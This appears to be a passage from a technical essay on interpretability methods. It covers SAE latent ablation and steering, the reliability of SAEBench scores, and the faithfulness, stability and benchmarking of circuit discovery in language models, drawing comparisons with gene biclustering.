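In the same comparison, agreement between runs was a poor guide to accuracy. MultiCluster gave identical results across runs despite its low accuracy, while SSLB, the most accurate algorithm in simulations, had a similarity of only 0.28 between runs on the mouse data. Across all nine algorithms, the rank correlation between accuracy and similarity between runs is about −0.5. Nine algorithms are too few to conclude that unstable methods are better, but the result doesn't support choosing a method for its stability.

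A stronger intervention was easier to detect. In a second dataset, of human blood cells, three of the algorithms returned a bicluster consisting mainly of samples from multiple sclerosis patients treated with the drug interferon beta. The bicluster included several cell types, so differences between them can't explain the grouping.

### Removing or amplifying a latent

A knockout disables one gene and leaves the biologist to infer the module. In a neural network, an experimenter can remove the proposed module itself. Ablating latent i subtracts its whole contribution from an activation vector, and steering adds more of its direction:

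ablation: x′ = x − zᵢdᵢ

steering: x′ = x + αdᵢ

Here zᵢ is the latent's activity, dᵢ is its direction, and α is a strength the experimenter chooses. The experimenter then compares the network's output with and without the change.

Changing a latent in a network gives a much cleaner comparison than knocking out a gene in a mouse. A knockout mouse usually develops without the gene, so other genes may compensate, and the biologist has to compare different animals. The experimenter can run the same network on the same text twice and change one latent on one token, so nothing else can explain a difference in the output. The experimenter can also vary the strength of the change, and test both whether removing the latent stops a behaviour and whether adding it produces one.

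But a clear effect doesn't prove that the latent is the right unit. In the earlier example, two features always occur together. Feature A has the direction (1, 0), feature B has the direction (0, 1), and the SAE has merged them into one latent that points halfway between them. Suppose the network uses only A, and its score for some output is four times the first coordinate.

| Input | Activation before ablation | After ablating the merged latent | Change in output score |
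|---|---|---|---|
| A and B together | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | −4 |
| A alone | (1, 0) | (0.5, −0.5) | −2 |

On ordinary text, where the features always occur together, ablating the merged latent has the same effect as removing A. Steering with it can also raise the score by 4. Both experiments would seem to confirm the latent, although half of it is irrelevant to the behaviour. The mistake shows up only on an unusual input that contains A without B, where ablation removes half of A and leaves a negative amount of B.

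Another weakness of steering is that almost any direction will work if the experimenter pushes hard enough. A direction with a cosine similarity of only 0.05 to the one the network uses will, at 20 times the strength, move the activations equally far along the network's direction, with many side effects. Random directions at the same strength are a fair control, but simpler methods are a tougher comparison. Chanin cites a study in which steering with SAE latents worked less well than both prompting the model and steering with the difference between average activations on texts with and without the concept.

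An ablation that has no effect is ambiguous too. If two latents can each support a behaviour, ablating just one may leave the behaviour unchanged, even though the network uses both.

### An intervention benchmark and a perfect SAE

Since many changes can alter a behaviour, a useful score has to measure whether an intervention affects its target and leaves everything else unchanged. SAEBench, a widely used collection of tests for SAEs, includes two such scores. Both measure the effect on linear probes, not on the network's own output.

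Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) trains a probe for each of several related classes, such as professions. It ablates the latents that matter most to one probe, and the score is the drop in that probe's accuracy minus the drop in the others'. If accuracy falls by 0.30 for nurses and by 0.05 for other professions, the score is 0.25. Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a deliberately biased probe, trained for example on texts in which all the doctors are men. It ablates the latents associated with gender and measures how much of the bias disappears.

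Chanin tested these scores on the artificial activations of *SynthSAEBench*, where the true features are known. The test included 35 trained SAEs of five types and several controls. The controls ranged from a perfect SAE, built from the 4,096 most common true directions and their exact activities, to two SAEs with random weights and one whose directions had been shuffled among its latents. A sound score should rank the perfect SAE first.

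SCR ranked the perfect SAE below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs, even at the standard setting of ten ablated latents. One possible reason is that a perfect SAE may need only one latent to represent the unwanted property, so the test also removes nine that have little to do with it.

The next table shows how well each score tracked the SAEs' match to the true directions, as a rank correlation:

| Score | 10 latents ablated | 100 latents ablated | 500 latents ablated |
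|---|---|---|---|
| SCR | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |
| TPP, common features | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| TPP, rare features | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.71 |

With 500 latents ablated, better SAEs tended to get worse SCR scores. At its standard setting, TPP was unrelated to SAE quality. It tracked quality better on the rare features, which Chanin included as a negative control because the SAEs have too few latents to represent them. Sparse probing did better, with correlations of 0.55 to 0.82 on combinations of common and rare features. But with 16 latents per probe, its accuracy on single common features exceeded 0.99 for almost every trained SAE, so it could hardly distinguish between good SAEs.

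Tests on Gemma-2-2B support the case against SCR and TPP. With 500 latents ablated, both scores fell as SAE training continued. With 50 ablated, the TPP score of a single SAE averaged 0.094 over five evaluations, with a standard deviation of 0.021. Chanin calculates that the scores of two SAEs would need to differ by 0.083, almost as much as that average, for one evaluation of each to reliably distinguish them.

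In causal editing, an experimenter changes one fact, tries to preserve others, and measures the network's actual output. The test's combined score was far more repeatable, with a standard deviation of 0.001. However, SAEs with partly random directions matched fully trained ones on this test, and researchers can't check it against planted features in artificial activations, which contain no facts to edit.

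Whether SCR appears to be a good measure of quality also depends on the simulation. When Chanin varied the artificial data within reasonable limits, the correlation between SCR and the match to the true directions ranged from 0.90 to −0.10. A researcher who tried only the most favourable version would have concluded that SCR was excellent.

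## Checking a proposed circuit

To find a circuit, a researcher starts with a behaviour and a set of prompts that call for it. The most studied example is indirect object identification. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", a language model should continue with "Mary". The researcher then looks for the parts of the network that produce that answer.

### Scoring connections and keeping the highest

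The parts are usually attention heads, which move information between tokens, and MLP layers, which process each token separately. An edge is a connection through which one part reads another's output. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, counts 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 144 heads and 12 MLP layers. Most searches work like this:

1. Pair each prompt with a counterfactual prompt that has a different answer, such as one in which Mary gives the apple.
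2. Run the network on both and record what every edge carries.
3. Score each edge by how much the output would change if the edge carried its counterfactual value.
4. Average the scores over the prompts and keep the edges with the highest ones.

The output measure, m, is usually the network's raw score for the right answer minus its raw score for the counterfactual answer. Swapping the edges one at a time, known as activation patching, takes a separate run for each edge. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates all the effects at once:

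effect of an edge ≈ (a′ − a) · ∂m/∂a

Here a is the edge's value on the original prompt, a′ is its value on the counterfactual prompt, and the derivative measures how m responds to a small change in a. That response may be nonlinear between the two prompts, so a refinement called EAP-IG averages the derivative over several points between them. Another method, ACDC, deletes edges one by one as long as the output hardly changes, much as Cheng and Church's algorithm deletes genes and conditions.

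### Faithfulness

To test a circuit, the researcher leaves its edges alone and gives all the others their counterfactual values. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, define faithfulness as

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

where N is the full network, C is the circuit, and ∅ is the network with every edge replaced. Suppose the full network prefers "Mary" by 4 points, and replacing everything makes it prefer "John" by 2, so m(∅) is −2. A circuit that prefers "Mary" by 2.5 has a faithfulness of (2.5 + 2)/(4 + 2) = 0.75. A circuit that prefers "Mary" by 5.5 scores 1.25. Scores above 1 are possible because a circuit can leave out parts of the network that argue against the answer.

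The faithfulness score can be very misleading on a single prompt. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) found a prompt on which faithfulness differed from 1 by about 80 at some circuit sizes. They attribute most such extremes to the score's denominator, which is the change in the network's own preference when the prompt is switched. If that change is only 0.05, a circuit that is off by 0.5 gets a score that is off by 10.

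The score also depends on what counts as outside the circuit. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* compares a strict test that preserves only the selected edges with a looser one that preserves every outgoing edge of any component with at least one selected edge. The looser test raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points, so part of a circuit's score can come from edges that it doesn't contain.

### A bicluster of prompts and edges

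The edge scores form a matrix with one row per prompt and one column per edge. A circuit is a set of edges together with a set of prompts on which those edges matter, so it has the same form as a bicluster. A search for a 200-edge circuit in GPT-2 small has about 10⁵²⁷ possible edge sets to choose from.

Unlike in biclustering, researchers usually choose the prompts by hand and then average over all of them, just as ordinary clustering averages over conditions. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) showed what this averaging can hide in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*. They used two unrelated tasks, addition and tracking which object is in which box, and searched for a circuit in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on each task alone and on an equal mixture of the two, keeping the top 5% of edges each time.

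| Prompts used in the search | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half and half | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The mixed circuit is mostly the two single-task circuits added together, even though it appears to explain both tasks very well. Of its edges, 28% belong to both single-task circuits, 70% to only one, and 2% to neither. High faithfulness is therefore not evidence that the prompts share a mechanism.

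Rai and colleagues' remedy is to cluster the prompts by their edge scores and then search for a circuit in each cluster, which amounts to biclustering in two steps. They treat the clusters as hypotheses, not as established mechanisms.

### No catalogue of circuits

Biologists would next test a module for enrichment, but circuits can't be tested this way because no independent catalogue assigns functions to a network's heads and edges. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) notes that explaining what a circuit's parts do still largely requires human analysis.

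Published circuits are a poor standard for checking a proposed circuit. The best-known one, for indirect object identification, consists of 26 attention heads in GPT-2 small, and its head numbers don't identify the corresponding heads in another network. Researchers also found it by intervening on the same network, so agreement with it would partly reflect the similarity of the methods. Biologists have the same problem when they check biclusters against Gene Ontology (GO) annotations that came from expression data.

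### Random circuits of equal size

Without a catalogue, the natural null model is a random circuit. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) turned this idea into formal tests in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*. They drew 100 random circuits by joining paths from the network's input to its output, then counted how many were less faithful than the proposed circuit. A proposed circuit has to beat at least 96 of the 100 to show, at the 5% significance level, that it beats at least 90% of random circuits.

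They also set three stricter tests. Equivalence requires the circuit and the full network to be about equally likely to outperform the other on a given prompt. Independence requires the performance of the network without the circuit to be unrelated to that of the full network. Minimality requires every edge to matter. To estimate the effect of removing a useless edge, they added random paths to the circuit and removed an edge from them.

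| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two circuits built into a network by design | pass | pass | pass |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | fail | pass | pass |
| Naming the next variable in Python documentation | fail | fail | pass |
| Indirect object identification | fail | fail | fail |
| Choosing a later year than the one given | fail | fail | fail |

All four discovered circuits easily beat random circuits of the same size on faithfulness, but none passed all three strict tests. About half of the edges in the later-year circuit and a fifth of those in the indirect-object circuit could be removed without much loss. Researchers had been scoring search algorithms against these circuits, so an algorithm could get a lower score for leaving out unnecessary edges. Passing the equivalence or independence test means only that the test detected no difference,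 and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often it would miss one.

Later studies confirm that beating random circuits is easy. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, each of 75 circuits beat all 100 random sets with the same number of edges. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that random circuits were 86 to 94 percentage points less faithful than discovered ones in four models. Almost any circuit that works at all will beat random ones, because random edges rarely connect into anything useful. For example, if a task needs one particular chain of four edges, a random 5% of the network's edges contains the whole chain about once in 160,000 draws.

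A better null would account for the search, as the Westfall–Young correction does for GO terms. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) exchanges labels within pairs and repeats the whole selection procedure. The proposed components must then outperform the best components the same search finds when the labels carry no information. Passing this test doesn't show that the set is minimal or unique, a limitation stated in the paper.

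### Resampling the prompts

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, applied the bootstrap to circuits by drawing 100 resamples of the prompts, running EAP-IG on each, and comparing the edges of the resulting circuits. They also tried new sets of prompts of the same kind, and paraphrases. The averages cover GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. Circuit error is the share of prompts on which the circuit and the full network give different answers.

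| Change to the prompts | Mean Jaccard index | Mean circuit error |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap resample | 0.561 | 0.440 |
| New set of the same kind | 0.790 | 0.300 |
| Paraphrases | 0.799 | 0.150 |

Two circuits of equal size with an index of 0.561 share 72% of their edges. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if the index averages above 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap resamples, and the average here is well below that. Resampling old prompts changes the circuit more than collecting new ones does, likely in part because a bootstrap resample contains only about 63% of the distinct prompts, so the edge scores rest on less information.

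Those scores are noisy. When Méloux and colleagues measured each edge's effect exactly, the standard deviation of the effect across prompts was often about half its mean. With EAP's estimates, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. Better estimates should therefore remove part of the instability. Wu and colleagues developed a variant of EAP-IG that weights each derivative by how much the edge's value changes at that point. Across samples of 1,000 prompts, the circuits it found overlapped with one another at least as much as those found by EAP-IG.

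Changing the settings had a larger effect than changing the prompts. Méloux and colleagues compared seven versions of the method on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. On indirect object identification, the lowest index between a version's circuit and the most typical one was 0.071. These circuits had nine and six edges and shared one. But both disagreed with the network on 69% of the prompts, so neither was a good explanation. The result for the later-year task is more worrying because circuits of 10 and 28 edges shared only three, although each matched the network's answer on about 80% of prompts.

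### Different edges, same function?

Two circuits with few edges in common might still do the same thing. Suppose a network can copy a name through either of two heads, and both routes begin with edge A. The circuits {A, B} and {A, C} work equally well, but their Jaccard index is only 0.33. Slightly different prompts could change which one the search returns.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* found this pattern in five Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, on the task of copying a token from earlier in the prompt. The prompts used either common or rare words. Repeated searches with the same kind of words gave an average index of 0.79 in the smallest model and 0.39 in the largest. The circuits for common and rare words also had different edges. But edges found only with one kind of word helped almost as much with the other kind, and the circuits' internal activity was interchangeable.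 To check that these tests could detect a difference, the study also applied them to small networks trained to use two different rules, and they did detect one.

Mahale reached the opposite conclusion about GPT-2 small and indirect object identification. He varied seven choices, including the search objective, the replacement values and the measure of success, and obtained 7,561 usable results. The median pair of circuits shared 4% of their edges, more than the roughly 0.3% expected by chance for circuits of 200 edges, but the circuits supported contradictory explanations. About 48% of the results implied that the behaviour came mainly from early layers, and 44% that it came mainly from late ones.

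Circuit size accounts for much of this disagreement. A third of the circuits had 10 edges, and more than a quarter had 10,000. The index for a 10-edge circuit and a 10,000-edge circuit cannot exceed 0.001, even if the larger contains the smaller. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size, the layers differed in 27% of pairs, compared with 38% for random circuits.

The circuits also behaved differently, and size does not explain why. Mahale compared which prompts each circuit got right, using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was between 0.016 and 0.047 at every size. The smallest circuits were right on only 51% of prompts, about the same as guessing between two names, so their disagreement means little. The largest were right on 95% but made their mistakes on different prompts. The two studies are compatible if circuits found by the same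 search method tend to be interchangeable and circuits found by different methods do not, but each study covers too few tasks to establish that.

A common response to instability is to keep the edges that recur. *CIRCUS* (2026) sorts edges into core, contingent and noise by how often they appear across settings, much as stability selection does with genes. Keeping only recurring edges can discard essential ones. In the example with two routes, only edge A appears every time, and A alone copies nothing. In the Pythia models, the edges common to all five kinds of prompt recovered 14–71% of the full circuit's accuracy. Keeping the edges shared by most kinds of prompt recovered at least 99% in every model but the smallest.

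### New prompts and new wording

A researcher can test a proposed circuit on new prompts without repeating the search, as long as the network stays the same, just as a biologist can test a gene list on a new dataset. For indirect object identification, Mueller and colleagues keep a private test set with names and objects that appear nowhere in the public data.

Changing the names is a mild test because the sentences keep the same structure. Rai and colleagues ran harder tests, such as using passive sentences, naming three people instead of two, or asking about a different box. They compared 136 pairs of variants across four tasks and three models. In 43 pairs, each circuit worked about as well on the other variant as that variant's own circuit did. In 86 pairs only one of the circuits transferred, and in seven neither did. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit found with questions about the first object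 in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

Edge overlap poorly predicted which circuits would transfer. The median overlap index was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways, 0.55 for pairs that transferred only one way, and 0.45 for pairs in which neither circuit transferred.

Wu and colleagues found an even sharper division in GPT-2 small. They identified a circuit for each prompt in a test of subject–verb agreement, and the circuits fell into two groups by sentence template, with almost no overlap between the groups. Two differences in method may explain why this seems to conflict with the index of 0.80 that Méloux and colleagues reported for paraphrases. Méloux and colleagues averaged over many prompts before choosing edges, which can hide such groups, and they did not paraphrase the subject–verb prompts. Wu and colleagues conclude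 that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable, since people can phrase a task in countless ways. A narrower claim about a stated set of templates can still be tested.

Researchers could also test whether a circuit reproduces the network's mistakes. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) separates prompts that a model answers correctly from those it gets wrong. Llama, for example, got 122 of 586 difficult science questions wrong. A circuit that explains how the network works should fail on many of the same questions.

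### Eighty-five perfect circuits

All of these checks would be easier to interpret if each behaviour had one correct circuit. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this on networks small enough to examine every possible circuit. One had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are several ways to compute it from simpler steps, including:

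- (A or B) and not (A and B)
- (A and not B) or (B and not A)

Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits in this network that computed XOR perfectly on their own. They then looked for ways to interpret each circuit by assigning every neuron a logical step consistent with its activity. The circuits had an average of 536 such interpretations each, or about 45,500 in total. They also started with two candidate algorithms and searched for neurons that responded to interventions as each algorithm predicted. They found perfect matches for both algorithms, 159 in total.

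As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number but still left more than one. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

These counts overstate the number of distinct mechanisms, because adding a useless edge to a perfect circuit may leave it perfect, and the larger version is then counted as another circuit. XOR also has only four input combinations, so the test is easy to pass. But removing duplicates would not resolve the conflict between the two algorithms, which describe different intermediate steps and both passed the intervention test.

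Researchers therefore can't realistically expect to find the one true circuit by maximising faithfulness. Choosing the smallest circuit doesn't solve the problem either, and Méloux and colleagues doubt that one extra node is a good reason to reject a completely different explanation. Researchers can still show that a circuit is sufficient for a behaviour, or that removing it destroys the behaviour. But to claim that the network uses one algorithm and not another, they need an experiment in which the two algorithms would produce different results.

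### Networks with known circuits

*Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) states that there is no established way to obtain a provably correct circuit for a real transformer. Researchers therefore build networks around a circuit. The tool Tracr translates a short program directly into a transformer's weights, but these look unlike the weights of an ordinary network. InterpBench trains a new network to carry out the same computation in the same places, with more natural weights. When the study applied this training to 30 further cases, only eight passed a check on the result.

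Mueller and colleagues' benchmark includes a network that was trained on indirect object identification and whose correct edges are known. This let the researchers measure AUROC, the probability that a method scores a correct edge above an incorrect one.

For ordinary networks they used faithfulness at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the faithfulness curve and 1, so 0 is best. These are some of the results for indirect object identification:

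| Method | AUROC, known circuit | CMD, GPT-2 small | CMD, Qwen-2.5 0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Exact activation patching | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| EAP | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| EAP-IG, steps between inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| EAP-IG, steps between activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

Exact patching had a nearly perfect CMD on GPT-2 but did worse than random scores at identifying the known circuit in another network. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have given this slow method too few prompts. It also tests each edge alone, which may not predict what happens when many edges change together. A good CMD in one network did not guarantee that the method would find the correct edges in another. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) reports a more direct failure in networks with known circuits, where faithfulness can rank the worse of two circuits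 of equal size above the better one.

CMD also gives little weight to small circuits, which are the ones a person might understand. Suppose a method's circuits recover nothing with up to 5% of the edges and everything with 10% or more. The method's CMD would be only 0.07, because it fails only over a narrow range of circuit sizes. In GPT-2 small, a circuit with 10% of the edges has more than 3,000 edges.

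Scores have improved since the benchmark appeared. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which one team averaged the edge scores of several methods and another discarded edges whose scores changed sign between bootstrap resamples. The second team, which also changed how it selected edges, lowered the CMD for GPT-2 from 0.03 to 0.02. On multiple-choice questions in Llama-3.1 8B, however, its CMD was 0.45, compared with 0.09 for plain EAP.

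*Slaying the Hydra* (2026) tested a newer method on 12 combinations of model and task, using circuits made of whole heads and layers. The method's CMD averaged 0.24, compared with 0.92 for MAttr, a rival method. MAttr scored better on the benchmark's other measure, the area under the faithfulness curve, mostly because its circuits favored the answer more strongly than the full network did. That measure is useful for finding the parts that promote an answer, but a circuit that exaggerates the network's preference does not accurately describe the network's behavior.

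InterpBench trains each network to implement one specified circuit. A method that finds all of these circuits might still perform poorly on an ordinary network, which may have several ways of computing the same answer.
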